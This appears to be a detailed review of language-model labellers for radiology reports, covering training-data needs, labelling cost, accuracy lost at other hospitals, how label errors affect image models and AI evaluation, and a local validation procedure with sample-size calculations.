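Lin and colleagues tested PromptRad on liver CT reports from one medical centre, with seven findings to label. They trained on reports from 2008–2014 and tested on 325 from 2015–2017. Marking every report as positive for all seven findings would give a macro-F1 of about 0.37.

| Labeller | Labelled reports for training | Macro-F1 |
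|---|---|---|
| Search for the name of the finding | none | 0.558 |
| NegBio, a rule-based labeller | none | 0.766 |
| GPT-4, zero-shot | none | 0.887 |
| PubMedBERT with a new classification head | 32 | 0.586 |
| PromptRad, hand-written sentence | 32 | 0.837 |
| PromptRad, automatically generated sentence | 32 | 0.892 |

With 32 training reports, ordinary fine-tuning did worse than rule-based labelling, while PromptRad's prompt-based training matched GPT-4 using a model small enough to run without a graphics card. With more than 128 reports, that advantage disappeared, and both PromptRad and ordinary fine-tuning scored above 0.90.

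The figure of 32 slightly understates how many labelled reports are needed. To find the best sentence, the team generated 100 candidates and trained the model with each, and comparing them fairly also needs labelled reports. They also drew the 32 reports so that each finding was as common as in the full set of 773, which required labels for the full set. Even so, each sample had only two or three reports with a hemangioma, a benign tumour of blood vessels. For that finding, searching for the word scored 0.983, better than every trained model.

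The PECertainty team varied the number of examples per category and compared their model with GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. The scores are macro-F1:

| Examples per category | PECertainty | GPT-3.5, examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.57 | – |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.65 | – |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.78 | – |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 7 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
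| 10 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| All 138 training reports | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

Trained on one example per category, PECertainty did no better than a labeller that always answers "definitely absent", which would score 0.26. Prompting GPT-3.5 worked better with so few examples because the model could already do part of the task.

Chance is a simpler explanation for the drop in scores after five examples than the team's suggestion that the extra examples were less useful. PECertainty labelled 32 of the 35 test reports correctly with five examples per category and 31 with ten. Each of the two rarer categories had only six test reports. The 95% confidence interval for PECertainty's score of 0.80 runs from 0.59 to 0.94.

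Fine-tuning can also fail outright on a training set of this size. After ordinary fine-tuning on all 138 reports, BioBERT had an accuracy of 0.66 and a macro-F1 of 0.26, the same as always answering "definitely absent". ClinicalBERT scored 0.87 after fine-tuning on the same reports, so a department can't assume that any medical encoder will work.

Simple labels need few reports. Tejani, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *Performance of Multiple Pretrained BERT Models to Automate and Accelerate Data Annotation*, fine-tuned five encoders to detect whether a chest X-ray report mentions each of four kinds of tube or catheter. The best AUROC for each device ranged from 0.85 to 0.93 with about 50 training reports, and from 0.98 to 0.996 with about 600. The team used additional labelled reports to decide when to stop training, so the smaller experiment needed about 100 in total. The models still missed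 the word "removal" in some reports and marked a device as present after a doctor had taken it out.

Judging whether a cancer has responded or progressed takes more training data. Elmarakeby and colleagues had 14,218 labelled reports, and most of the improvement came within the first 3,000 or so. With the full training set, a simple model that counts words came close to a BERT model that the team had further pretrained on the hospital's own reports:

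| Labeller | Progression: AUROC | Progression: F1 | Response: AUROC | Response: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts, trained | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| BERT with local pretraining, trained | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Flan-T5-XXL, zero-shot | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

The team describes BERT as only marginally better than word counts. That is fair for AUROC but less so for the labels themselves, since BERT found 81% of the reports describing progression and word counts found 66%, with similar precision. Flan-T5 did about as well as word counts without training on any of these reports, although its F1 depends on a cut-off that the team chose using labelled reports.

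### What does the labelling cost?

A radiology resident in Tejani and colleagues' study took an average of 20 seconds to label a report. At that speed, labelling 600 reports takes 3 hours and 20 minutes, and labelling 128 instead of 32 takes about half an hour more, so prompt-based training would save very little expert time. More detailed labels take longer. Shetty and colleagues put the time needed to mark every finding, body part and relation in a chest X-ray report at one to three minutes.

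Agreeing on what the labels mean can take more time than assigning them. Agarwal and colleagues took six months to label about 3,000 brain MRI reports. Two neuroradiologists labelled every report independently, a third settled the 5% they disagreed on, and a panel revised the criteria five times. Someone had to decide, for instance, how much brain shrinkage is abnormal for a patient's age. Prompting would still have required this work, because the team's prompt for Llama contained a shortened version of the same criteria.

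The objection that labelling takes too much work still holds for rare findings. Finding ten reports with a condition that occurs in 1% of reports means reading about 1,000. Even for PECertainty, getting ten examples of each category would have taken about 55 randomly chosen reports, because the rarest category made up only 18% of the data.

### Synthetic reports and confidence thresholds

If real examples are scarce, a language model can write more. Shetty and colleagues did this for uncertain findings such as "possible edema". Their software picked out common medical terms, retrieved two or three similar labelled examples, and prompted the Mixtral model to write a new sentence and its labels. A second model then checked and corrected the labels.

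Adding 50 synthetic examples to 50 real ones raised F1 for uncertain findings from 0.61 to 0.71, but adding more synthetic examples did not help. Training on all 309 real examples gave about 0.76, so real reports were still worth collecting.

Where real examples were plentiful, adding synthetic ones lowered F1 by 0.02 to 0.04 for body parts, definite findings and absent findings. The likely reason is missing labels, which train the model to ignore terms it should mark. A rough check suggested that 23% to 53% of recognisable terms in the synthetic sentences were unlabelled, depending on the type, although the check ignored context and may have exaggerated the problem.

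Shetty and colleagues also tried to reduce the amount of expert checking. For each type of label, they looked for a confidence threshold above which the model's answers were accurate enough to accept. A person would review the rest. With strict thresholds, the system accepted 140 of 255 test items. Its labels matched the experts' labels better on these items than on the rest (0.92 against 0.77, on a measure that penalises both missed and extra labels). For uncertain findings, no threshold selected labels that were accurate enough to accept.

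The team estimates that this would save 55% of the experts' time, which is probably too high. The 255 items appear to be single sentences, since the team split its 100 test reports into 511 sentences and used half of them for this test. A five-sentence report needs review if any of its sentences does, so the share of whole reports that could skip review would be far below 55%.

Thresholds are also among the first things to fail at another hospital, and Shetty and colleagues expect theirs to need recalibrating. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) gives an extreme example from models that read X-ray images. At a new hospital, one model still ranked images with edema above those without fairly well (AUROC above 0.82). But with the threshold chosen at the first hospital, it detected only 0.8% of edema cases, down from 42.4%. A text labeller that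 uses a threshold could fail in the same way.

### How much accuracy is lost at a second hospital?

Researchers have measured drops of very different sizes:

| Labeller and task | Measure | Training hospital | Other hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mottin and colleagues: response to cancer treatment, Lausanne to Geneva | Accuracy | 87% | 69% |
| The same task, Geneva to Lausanne | Accuracy | 83% | 78% |
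| Tang and colleagues: injury codes | Accuracy | 90% | 71% |
| Agarwal and colleagues: abnormal brain MRI, encoders without local pretraining | Balanced accuracy | 95.3% | 91.8% |
| The same encoders, pretrained on both hospitals' unlabelled reports | Balanced accuracy | 97.0% | 95.5% |
| Llama-3.0-70B, prompted, on the same task | Balanced accuracy | 97.1% | 94.0% |

The Swiss results come from *Multilingual RECIST classification of radiology reports using supervised learning* (Mottin, Goldman and colleagues, 2023). Both hospitals write in French, and the annotators followed the same guidelines, yet one model lost 18 percentage points at the other hospital. The models relied on counts of words and short phrases, and each was trained on only about 120 reports, so they were probably more sensitive to changes in wording than a BERT encoder would be. The team had also tuned each model on its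 home hospital's reports, which may have inflated its scores there.

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Application of the Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers Model*, used a BERT model to assign injury codes from short descriptions of trauma patients in Chongqing. They trained it on patients up to 2022. Macro-F1 was 0.84 on patients from 2023 and 2024 at the same hospital, and 0.68 on 244 patients at another centre in the city. The share of wrong codes nearly tripled between the two, from 10% to 29%, though the team describes the model's ability to generalise as high.

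Good results on later reports therefore don't guarantee good results at another hospital. For example, the cancer registry's encoders maintained their performance for three years, but this was on reports arriving at the same registry. *Fine-Tuned Large Language Model for Extracting Pretreatment Pancreatic Cancer* notes the same limitation in its own test, which used later CT reports from one institution.

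Some labellers lose very little performance at another hospital. *Deep learning to automate the labelling of head MRI datasets* reports minimal loss for one that classifies reports as normal or abnormal. The labeller's training reports came from a department of 17 neuroradiologists with different reporting styles, which may have prepared it for unfamiliar wording.

Pretraining on unlabelled reports also seems to help. In Agarwal and colleagues' tests, it more than halved the average drop in performance between the two London trusts. Prompted Llama, which was not fine-tuned, dropped nearly as much as the encoders without this pretraining. The second trust's reports may be harder to label, or the prompt may have suited the first trust better because the team had refined it on reports from there.

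A score from a second hospital is hard to interpret on its own. *Cancer type, stage and prognosis assessment from pathology reports using LLMs* describes 89% accuracy for cancer type and 70% for stage on 60 outside reports as strong generalisation. But staging is difficult for language models at any hospital, so the 70% could reflect that difficulty, accuracy lost in moving to a new hospital, or both.

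### Why does accuracy fall?

Reports of the same examination can look very different because some hospitals give radiologists a template with fixed headings and phrases, while others let them dictate freely. *Transfer language space with similar domain adaptation* found clear differences in language between templated and free-text reports on liver scans, which made it hard to label the free-text reports with a model trained only on templated ones. For one older type of model, fine-tuning across MRI and ultrasound reports raised F1 on free-text MRI reports from 0.76 to 0.87 but made little difference on templated reports.

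Report length also varies between hospitals. *Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging-large language model Meta AI* tested a fine-tuned Llama model for heart MRI reports at a second site, where the summaries were about a third shorter. The model's average F1 for detecting 29 conditions there was 0.78, generally slightly below the results at the main site.

Unfamiliar words can greatly reduce performance even within one hospital. When Warr and colleagues withheld pairs of severity words from their error detector's training data, performance fell most for "mild" and "severe" and least for "faint" and "intense". It would be hard to predict which unfamiliar phrases will matter at a new hospital.

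Abbreviations are riskier because a familiar one can have a different meaning at another hospital. In Lin and colleagues' liver reports, the radiologists labelled "R/O metastasis" ("rule out metastasis") as negative, although they counted suspicious findings as positive. At another hospital, a radiologist may write "R/O" to raise a possibility that needs checking. A labeller trained on Lin and colleagues' reports would then miss suspected metastases there.

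Language is the most obvious way hospitals can differ. Mottin and colleagues trained separate models for French and German because word counts from one language are useless in the other. Multilingual models transfer better, but fine-tuning them on English reports can still lower their scores in other languages, as it did for Schiavone and colleagues' three largest models on Danish reports.

PECertainty's macro-F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.77 on 420 reports from Baystate Medical Center, which had annotated its reports under different rules. Those rules had only two categories, definite and probable, so the team merged the model's two definite categories. Deciding only whether a report is definite should be easier than also deciding whether the embolism is present, but the model found only half of the 64 "probable" reports. The new rules, the new hospital's wording and the small training set could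 all have contributed, and the study cannot separate their effects.

The mix of patients also matters. The cancer had disappeared completely in 12 of Lausanne's 120 reports and 22 of Geneva's 122. The Lausanne model, which was trained on few examples of that category, did worst on it in Geneva, with an F1 of 0.48. Courtman, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining transformer-based classification of radiology reports*, fine-tuned an encoder on head MRI reports from patients with Parkinson's disease and matched controls, whose median age was 70. They warn that patients and reporting styles may differ at other hospitals and that the model may need further training.

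### Does a student model inherit its teacher's errors?

A hospital can avoid most manual labelling by having one model, the teacher, label the reports used to train another, the student. The student is more likely to copy the teacher's errors if they are consistent. If the teacher mislabels 10% of reports at random, most labels for any common phrase are still right, so the student can learn the correct rule and become more accurate than the teacher. But if the teacher marks a tube as present whenever a report describes its removal, every such label is wrong and the student will learn the mistake.

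Yu and colleagues' results with Qwen2.5-3B fit this account. They trained the model on CheXbert's labels, yet it scored slightly higher than CheXbert on the two test sets that did not use CheXbert's labelling scheme.

Kehl, Jee and colleagues (2024) compared two teacher models in *Shareable artificial intelligence to extract cancer outcomes from electronic health records*. They wanted a model that Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston could share without exposing patient records, since a model trained on private records can reveal something about them. In one test, an attacker could partly tell which notes had been used to train a deliberately overfitted teacher (AUROC 0.71).

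The team therefore trained a teacher model on Dana-Farber's labelled reports and used it to label 217,642 imaging reports from MIMIC-IV, a de-identified collection from another hospital. The student model was trained only on the MIMIC reports and the teacher's labels. It scored an AUROC above 0.90 for every outcome, both at Dana-Farber and at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York. This is one of the best transfer results for a trained labeller, but conditions were favourable because both centres used the same label definitions and AUROC is unaffected by a badly placed threshold.

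The second teacher was Llama-3-70B, which labelled the MIMIC documents from a prompt. Its students did worse on most outcomes. The worst result was on oncologists' notes, where the student's AUROC for whether the patient had any cancer was 0.48, about chance level. The Dana-Farber teacher's student was trained on the same kind of document and scored above 0.90 on the same question, so the main problem must be Llama's labels. Llama may have labelled "any cancer" differently from the Dana-Farber annotators, for example by counting a cancer that the patient no longer had.

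A small set of expert labels can correct some of the errors a model learns from rule-generated labels. For example, after a second round of training on 1,000 expert-labelled reports, CheXbert outperformed the rules that had supplied its first labels. But experts can only correct mistakes that occur in the reports they label. If the rules mislabel reports that describe the removal of a tube, and none of the 1,000 reports describes one, the model will probably keep making that mistake.

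## What do labelling errors do once they enter a radiology workflow?

The harm from a wrong label depends on how the label is used. If staff use labels only to decide which reports to read first, they will still reach a mislabelled report eventually. If they use labels to find patients who need follow-up, a patient the labeller missed may never get it. Random errors in the training data for an image model do little harm, but errors that follow a pattern can ruin the model. Such errors can also make a failing image-reading AI look good when the labels are used to test it.

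### What 95% sensitivity means for a rare finding

Suppose a labeller searches 10,000 reports for a finding present in 2% of them, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 97%. It finds 190 of the 200 positive reports and misses ten. It also flags 3% of the 9,800 negative reports, or 294, so only 39% of the 484 reports it flags are positive.

The table compares this labeller with two that are close to chance. Their error rates come from the cancer registry's 2021 and 2022 tests of GatorTron before fine-tuning, and are applied here to a rarer finding.

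| Labeller | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alarms | False alarms | Missed | Alarms that are right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good labeller | 95% | 97% | 190 | 294 | 10 | 39% | 97.0% |
| Untuned GatorTron, 2021 rates | 2% | 99% | 4 | 98 | 196 | 4% | 97.1% |
| Untuned GatorTron, 2022 rates | 86% | 10% | 172 | 8,820 | 28 | 2% | 11.5% |

With the 2021 rates, GatorTron misses 196 of 200 patients but still has slightly higher accuracy than the good labeller. With the 2022 rates, it finds 172 patients, but only by flagging 90% of all reports. A random selection of the same size would include about 180.

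### Ordering reports for review

A labeller reads a report after a radiologist has described the finding. A department might use the labels to sort finished reports, for example so that someone can check that the referring doctor knows about a pneumothorax. If the labeller misses the pneumothorax, the report stays in the ordinary queue and the check comes late. If it flags a normal report, a reviewer takes a minute to read it and the reports behind it wait a little longer.

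A precision of 39% is good enough for deciding which reports to review first. Reviewers who start with the flagged reports will find 190 of the 200 patients after reading 484 reports. If they read in random order, they would need about 9,500. With GatorTron's 2021 rates, the flagged reports would include four of the patients, and the other 196 would wait about as long as they would in random order.

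The misses become much more serious if reviewers read only the flagged reports. At the 86.9% recall that Imaging Technology News gives for GPT-4 on critical findings, they would never see the reports of about 26 of the 200 patients with such findings. A larger share of GPT-4's alarms would probably be false than in its test, because the test reports came from intensive care, where critical findings are likely to be much more common than 2%.

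### Finding patients who need follow-up

Staff usually discover a labeller's false alarms quickly but may never discover its misses. Suppose a report recommends another CT in six months for a lung nodule. If the labeller misses the recommendation, the patient does not appear on the follow-up list, and staff who work from the list have no reason to open the report. If the labeller flags a patient who needs no follow-up, someone will probably notice when they open the record. If nobody does, the patient may get a worrying letter or an unnecessary scan.

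Software that misses some patients can still be better than the existing system. *New Study Shows Benefits of AI Analysis for Ultrasound Reports* (Hall, 2026) describes a search for fatty liver disease in 28,795 ultrasound reports on 20,422 patients. Only 22% of the patients with the disease had a diagnosis in their health records. The software found another 4,036 patients through their reports.

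The study seems to have had no independent standard for who had the disease. According to Hall, 85% of the patients had evidence of it in their ultrasound reports, 22% had a recorded diagnosis and 7% had both. With the overlap counted once, these figures add up to exactly 100%, as they would if the researchers had counted everyone whom either source identified. In that case, every false alarm by the software added a patient to the total and made the hospital's records look less complete.

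False alarms would not change the main result much. The figures imply about 5,170 patients in total. If the software had a specificity of 97% for each patient, roughly 470 of the 4,036 flagged patients would be false alarms, and removing them would raise the share with a recorded diagnosis from 22% to only 24%. But without a check, those 470 people could end up with a wrong diagnosis in their records.

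The software may also have missed patients. It found fatty liver in the ultrasound reports of only about a third of patients with a recorded diagnosis (7 of every 22). Some of the others may have been diagnosed by a different test, so this fraction does not measure the software's sensitivity. Hall gives no error rate for the software and does not say whether anyone contacted the patients it found.

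### Random errors in training data

Developers often train image models on X-rays paired with labels taken from their reports. In the training set, a false negative labels an X-ray with a visible pneumothorax "absent", and a false positive labels a normal X-ray "present". A single error among thousands of labels has almost no effect.

Even many errors may do little harm if they are random, meaning that the chance of a wrong label does not depend on anything else in the image. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that image *x* shows the finding. The probability that its label is positive is then

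*P*(positive label | *x*) = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × *p*(*x*).

For the good labeller this is 0.03 + 0.92 *p*(*x*). An image that is more likely to show the finding is still more likely to have a positive label, so the labels preserve the correct ranking. Given enough images, a model can learn to rank them as well as it would from perfect labels, though its probabilities will be inaccurate. For GatorTron with the 2021 rates, the factor in front of *p*(*x*) is only 0.01, so a model can learn almost nothing from the labels.

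In practice the number of images is limited, so random errors do some harm. *CliQ-RRG* (2026) reports a test using deliberately corrupted labels for MIMIC-CXR. The image classifier's F1 was 0.505 without added errors, 0.481 with 10% of labels corrupted and 0.402 with 30%, a drop of about a fifth from the uncorrupted score.

### Errors that follow a pattern

ChestX-ray14 is a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, with labels that software extracted from the reports. For *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), the radiologist Oakden-Rayner looked at 50 images for each label. Of the images labelled "emphysema", a lung disease, only 14% showed it even on a generous reading, while 86% showed subcutaneous emphysema, which is air under the skin. The software had evidently matched the word without distinguishing the two conditions.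 An image model trained on these labels would learn mainly to detect air under the skin, and adding more images labelled the same way would not help.

Oakden-Rayner judged 90% of the pneumothorax labels correct, but 80% of the positive cases had a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. A model could score well by detecting drains and still miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. Among images without a drain, only 60% of the labels were correct, though this figure is probably based on about a dozen images.

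Testing the model on other images from the same collection will not reveal either problem, because the test labels have the same flaws. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* warns that such a model can score well and then fail in use. ChestX-ray14 is still a standard benchmark, according to Matsuo and colleagues.

Newer studies can also test image models against automatic labels that contain errors. *Automated chest X-ray disease screening using large language models* (Zhang, Vasudev and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to label about 2,100 MIMIC-CXR studies as "diseased" or "no disease", then trained image models on most of them and tested on the rest. The best model's AUROC of 0.832 therefore measures agreement with GPT-4o's labels. A radiologist checked 210 of the reports and found that GPT-4o had missed 12 of the 126 diseased ones.

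High average agreement can also hide errors in the labels for one finding. *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* reports that the existing labels in CT-RATE, a public chest CT dataset, agreed with GPT-5.4's in 96.4% of cases overall but in only 79.4% for lymphadenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes). Radiologists reviewed 100 of the lymphadenopathy disagreements and judged only GPT-5.4's label correct in 91. Some of the existing labels were positive simply because the report mentioned small lymph nodes. An image model trained on these labels could learn to flag normal nodes.

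Converting uncertain labels to yes or no can also introduce systematic errors. In *Effect of Radiology Report Labeler Quality on Deep Learning Models*, Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021) trained image models on the CheXpert X-rays with labels from several labellers and tested them against radiologists' readings of 500 studies. For an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the heart and the structures around it), the model trained on labels from the CheXpert rules had an AUROC of 0.69 when uncertain labels counted as negative and 0.30 when they counted as positive. The second model usually ranked images without the condition above images with it. Random label errors alone would not cause this unless they were so common that the labels' sensitivity and specificity added up to less than 100%.

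The same conversion raised the AUROC for atelectasis from 0.70 to 0.75, so neither rule is right for every finding. The effect of the conversion also depends on how many labels are uncertain. Kreutzer and colleagues found no significant difference between the two rules for their arm and hand X-rays, but GPT-4o had marked very few labels as uncertain. Developers can also leave uncertain labels out. In *GreenRFM* (2026), a study of CT scans, this gave an AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.844 when uncertain labels counted as negative.

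### Machine labels against human labels

Few studies train the same image model on both machine and human labels. *Automated Labeling of German Chest X-Ray Radiology Reports using Deep Learning* (Wollek, Haitzer and colleagues, 2023) did so for pneumothorax, using 4,507 training X-rays from Munich. Radiologists assigned the human labels after looking at both the image and the report.

| Source of the training labels | Sensitivity of the labels | Specificity of the labels | AUROC of the image model |
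|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | reference | reference | 0.934 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 97.2% | 99.5% | 0.939 |
| Rules | 99.7% | 99.1% | 0.858 |

The fine-tuned labeller's output was as useful for training as the radiologists' labels, at least for this one finding. The result for the rules is puzzling because their labels were about as accurate as BERT's. If the published rates hold for the training images, the rules mislabelled about 34 of them and BERT about 48.

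An earlier paper on the rules, *German CheXpert Chest X-ray Radiology Report Labeler* (2023), attributes the image model's weaker performance to noise from counting uncertain findings as positive. But 34 wrong labels seem too few to weaken the image model that much, even if they followed a pattern. Chance differences between training runs may be a better explanation. The confidence intervals do not rule this out, because Wollek and colleagues calculated them by resampling the test images without repeating the training.

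Two studies that people might cite as further support did not make this comparison. *Automated Labelling of Radiology Reports with LLMs* describes an ankle-fracture model trained on 15,896 X-rays labelled by Mixtral. The labels were 92% accurate, and the image model reached an AUROC of 0.926. The article calls this comparable to manual labelling but mentions no model trained on human labels for the same X-rays.

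Kreutzer and colleagues did not compare their image models with ones trained on human labels, so the effect of GPT-4o's labelling errors is unknown. Their results suggest that other factors can affect performance more. About 99% of the labels were right for both clavicles and thumbs, yet AUROC for detecting any fracture was about 0.95 for clavicles and 0.70 for thumbs.

### Checking an image-reading AI against reports

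Hospitals that buy an AI to detect bleeding on head CT need to know whether it works on their own patients. Having radiologists re-read thousands of scans is expensive, so some teams label the existing reports and compare the AI's findings with those labels. Chavoshi, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2025), in *Real World Performance Evaluation*, describe such a check, in which GPT-4o labelled 52,719 head CT reports.

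In this use, the labeller's mistakes look like the AI's mistakes. If the labeller misses a bleed that the AI correctly found, the comparison counts a false alarm against the AI. If the labeller marks a bleed in a normal report and the AI correctly found none, the comparison counts a missed bleed against the AI.

For a rare finding, the second kind of error can make an accurate AI appear to miss most cases. Suppose a perfect AI reads the 10,000 scans in the earlier example, and the good labeller supplies the reference standard. The labeller marks 484 reports as positive and the AI flags only 190 of those scans, so its apparent sensitivity is 39%. A real decline in sensitivity would also be hard to see. If the true value fell from 95% to 80%, the apparent value would fall by only about 6 percentage points.

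Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated this effect at higher prevalences. When 10% of patients had the disease, a labeller with perfect sensitivity and 90% specificity made a perfect AI appear to find only about 53% of cases. The abstract gives the labeller's specificity as 95%, but that would produce 69%. When 90% of patients had the disease, the cases the labeller missed instead lowered the AI's apparent specificity to about 53%.

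In these simulations the AI usually looked worse than it was. But the simulations assumed that the labeller and the AI make their mistakes independently, and a failing AI can look good if they make the same ones. Suppose that the good labeller's 294 false alarms all come from reports of a scalp haematoma, a bruise outside the skull. A bad AI finds only half of the real bleeds and also mistakes those 294 haematomas for bleeds:

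| Image AI | True sensitivity | Apparent sensitivity | True precision | Apparent precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 39% | 100% | 95% |
| Misses half the bleeds, flags scalp haematomas | 50% | 80% | 25% | 99% |

The bad AI appears much better than the perfect one. Complete overlap is an extreme assumption, but language models do make this mistake. In *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025) had nine models read the reports of 29,766 head CTs to check a commercial bleeding detector. The models often misread scalp haematomas as bleeding inside the skull, although the prompt specified "intracranial".

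A labeller that performs near chance can hide an AI's failure even if the two don't make the same mistakes. If the reference labels came from a labeller with GatorTron's 2021 rates, a broken AI that never flagged anything would agree with 99.0% of them, compared with 97.1% for a perfect AI.

In the study by Flanders and colleagues, the smallest model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights, performed at chance, with an AUROC of 0.50 on 1,490 reports that two radiologists had reviewed. The best models reached only 0.78. The detector and the models' majority vote disagreed on most of these reports, so all the scores are probably lower than they would be on ordinary reports.

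The choice of labeller considerably changed how well the detector appeared to perform. On the same scans, it had a precision of 0.59 and a sensitivity of 0.51 with GPT-4o as the reference standard, and 0.74 and 0.46 with a vote of the eight open models. Its accuracy was 94% or 95% with every labeller compared, so a hospital that tracked only accuracy would not have noticed the difference.

Flanders and colleagues recommend combining several models, partly because the detector agreed more closely with the combined labels than with GPT-4o's. This is a weak reason, because a labeller that made the same mistakes as the detector would agree with it even more closely. On the reviewed reports, GPT-4o was right more often than the eight-model vote (78% against 65%), but the team selected those reports in a way that put the vote at a disadvantage.

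The radiologists in this study could see the detector's result when they wrote their reports. This is a further source of false agreement, and even a perfect labeller could not remove it. If the detector misses a bleed and the radiologist, reassured, misses it too, the report will say there is no bleed and the comparison will count the detector as right. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* proposes monitoring the detector with a group of other models instead of manual labels.

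## What should a hospital check before it relies on a labeller?

Before relying on a labeller, a hospital should measure its errors on the hospital's own recent reports, which is called local validation. Published results are a poor substitute because they usually come from other hospitals. Of the 67 radiology studies that Al Zaabi and colleagues reviewed, 53 took place at a single centre, and more than 80% of the studies reviewed by Sakai and Lam used English-language data. Regulators often will not have examined the labeller either.

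### The procedure

1. Write down what each label means. The definitions should specify which sections of the report count, how to treat phrases such as "likely pneumonia", and whether "not mentioned" is the same as "negative".
2. Decide what the labels are for, and set an error limit for that use before seeing any results.
3. Draw a sample of recent reports from every site and scanner type the labeller will cover. Keep these reports separate from the ones used to write the prompt.
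4. Have two readers label the sample independently, from the text alone and without seeing the labeller's answers. A third reader settles disagreements.
5. Run the labeller exactly as it will run in practice, with the same model version, prompt and answer-parsing script. An answer that contains no valid label counts as an error.
6. Compare the scores with the chance level and with a simple keyword search.
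7. Read the errors, and count them separately for each finding, scanner type, language and patient group.
8. Repeat the check after any change of model, prompt or report template.

The acceptable error rate depends on how the hospital will use the labels. The British Columbia cancer registry, for example, requires 98% sensitivity because a missed report means an unrecorded tumour. If the labels will serve as a reference standard for an image-reading AI, false alarms matter more. For a finding present in 2% of reports, a labeller with 95% sensitivity needs about 99.8% specificity for nine out of ten of its positive labels to be right.

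The agreement between the two readers limits how precisely a hospital can measure the labeller. Overall agreement is misleading for rare findings. Suppose each reader marks 100 of 5,000 reports as positive, and 85 of these are the same reports. The readers agree on 99.4% of all reports, but each agrees with only 85% of the other's positives. With that much disagreement, the definitions need more work before the hospital scores the labeller.

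Comparing the labeller with the keyword search shows whether the hospital needs a language model at all. It may not need one for some findings. In Lin and colleagues' liver reports, searching for the word "hemangioma" identified hemangiomas better than every trained model did. If the labeller barely beats the search, its high score probably reflects easy reports.

A labeller can perform well on average and still fail for one group of patients. For example, a labeller that finds 89 of 90 positives in adults' reports and 6 of 10 in children's has an overall sensitivity of 95%. The children's figure of 60% is very uncertain because it rests on only ten positives (95% interval about 31% to 83%). A hospital with these results should collect more children's reports before deciding whether the labeller is safe to use on them.

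### How many reports does the sample need?

The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of positive reports, not on the size of the whole sample. If the labeller finds a share *p* of *n* positive reports, Wilson's formula gives a 95% confidence interval, with *z* = 1.96:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 95 out of 100, the interval is about 89% to 98%. The table shows how the interval narrows with more positives, and how many randomly chosen reports a department would need to read, on average, to find that many positives.

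| Positives found | 95% interval for sensitivity | Reports to read at 10% prevalence | Reports to read at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 76–99% | 200 | 1,000 |
| 95 of 100 | 89–98% | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 190 of 200 | 91–97% | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 380 of 400 | 92–97% | 4,000 | 20,000 |

The department should compare the lower end of the interval with its error limit. If it requires 90% sensitivity, finding 95 of 100 positives is not quite enough, but finding 190 of 200 is. A stricter limit needs more evidence. To show with 95% confidence that sensitivity is at least 98%, the labeller would have to find 149 positives without missing any.

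The resident in Tejani and colleagues' study took 20 seconds to read each report. At that speed, reading 5,000 reports takes about 28 hours, or 56 hours in total if two people read every report. A hospital can use one random sample to check several findings, but labelling them all takes longer per report, and the rarest findings will still have too few positives.

### Enriched sampling

A department can reduce the reading by deliberately choosing more reports that are likely to be positive. This is called enriched sampling. Take the earlier labeller with 95% sensitivity and 97% specificity, which flagged 484 of 10,000 reports. The department divides the reports into three groups and reads a different share of each:

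| Group | Reports | Reports read | Positives among them | Reports that each one read represents | Estimated positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the labeller | 484 | 242 | 95 | 2 | 190 |
| Not flagged, but the text names the finding | 1,200 | 240 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Neither | 8,316 | 300 | 0 | 27.7 | 0 |

The readers see 782 reports instead of 5,000, and 97 of them are positive. But the raw counts give the wrong error rates because the sample no longer resembles the hospital's reports. The correction is to multiply each count by the number of reports that each one read represents:

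| Measure | From the raw counts | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95/97 = 98% | 190/200 = 95% |
| Specificity | 538/685 = 79% | 9,506/9,800 = 97% |
| Prevalence | 97/782 = 12% | 200/10,000 = 2% |

Precision needs no correction here, because it concerns only the flagged reports, and the department chose those at random from within their group.

The corrected sensitivity is less precise than it would be with 5,000 random reports, because it depends heavily on the two misses in the second group, each of which counts five times. One more such miss would lower the estimate to 93%, and a rough 95% interval runs from 84% to 99%. Reading more of the second group is the best way to narrow the interval, since most of the misses are there.

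The third group is harder to deal with because, even if a sample of 300 reports contains no positives, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate is still about 1%. In a group of 8,316, that would be 83 missed patients. The interval above therefore assumes that hardly any report describes the finding without naming it. A broad search list with synonyms, abbreviations and misspellings makes that assumption more plausible, but someone still has to check it.

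The method also saves little work for a finding that radiologists routinely rule out. If most chest X-ray reports contain "no pneumothorax", most of them will fall into the second group. A second labeller of a different type can then help divide the reports, because one labeller may flag reports that the other missed.

### Changes and monitoring after deployment

When the model or prompt changes, the hospital can rerun the labeller on its existing test reports. It should also compare the old and new versions on recent reports. If their labels differ on 60 of 5,000 reports, readers can find out which version is better by checking those 60. This comparison will not reveal errors that both versions make.

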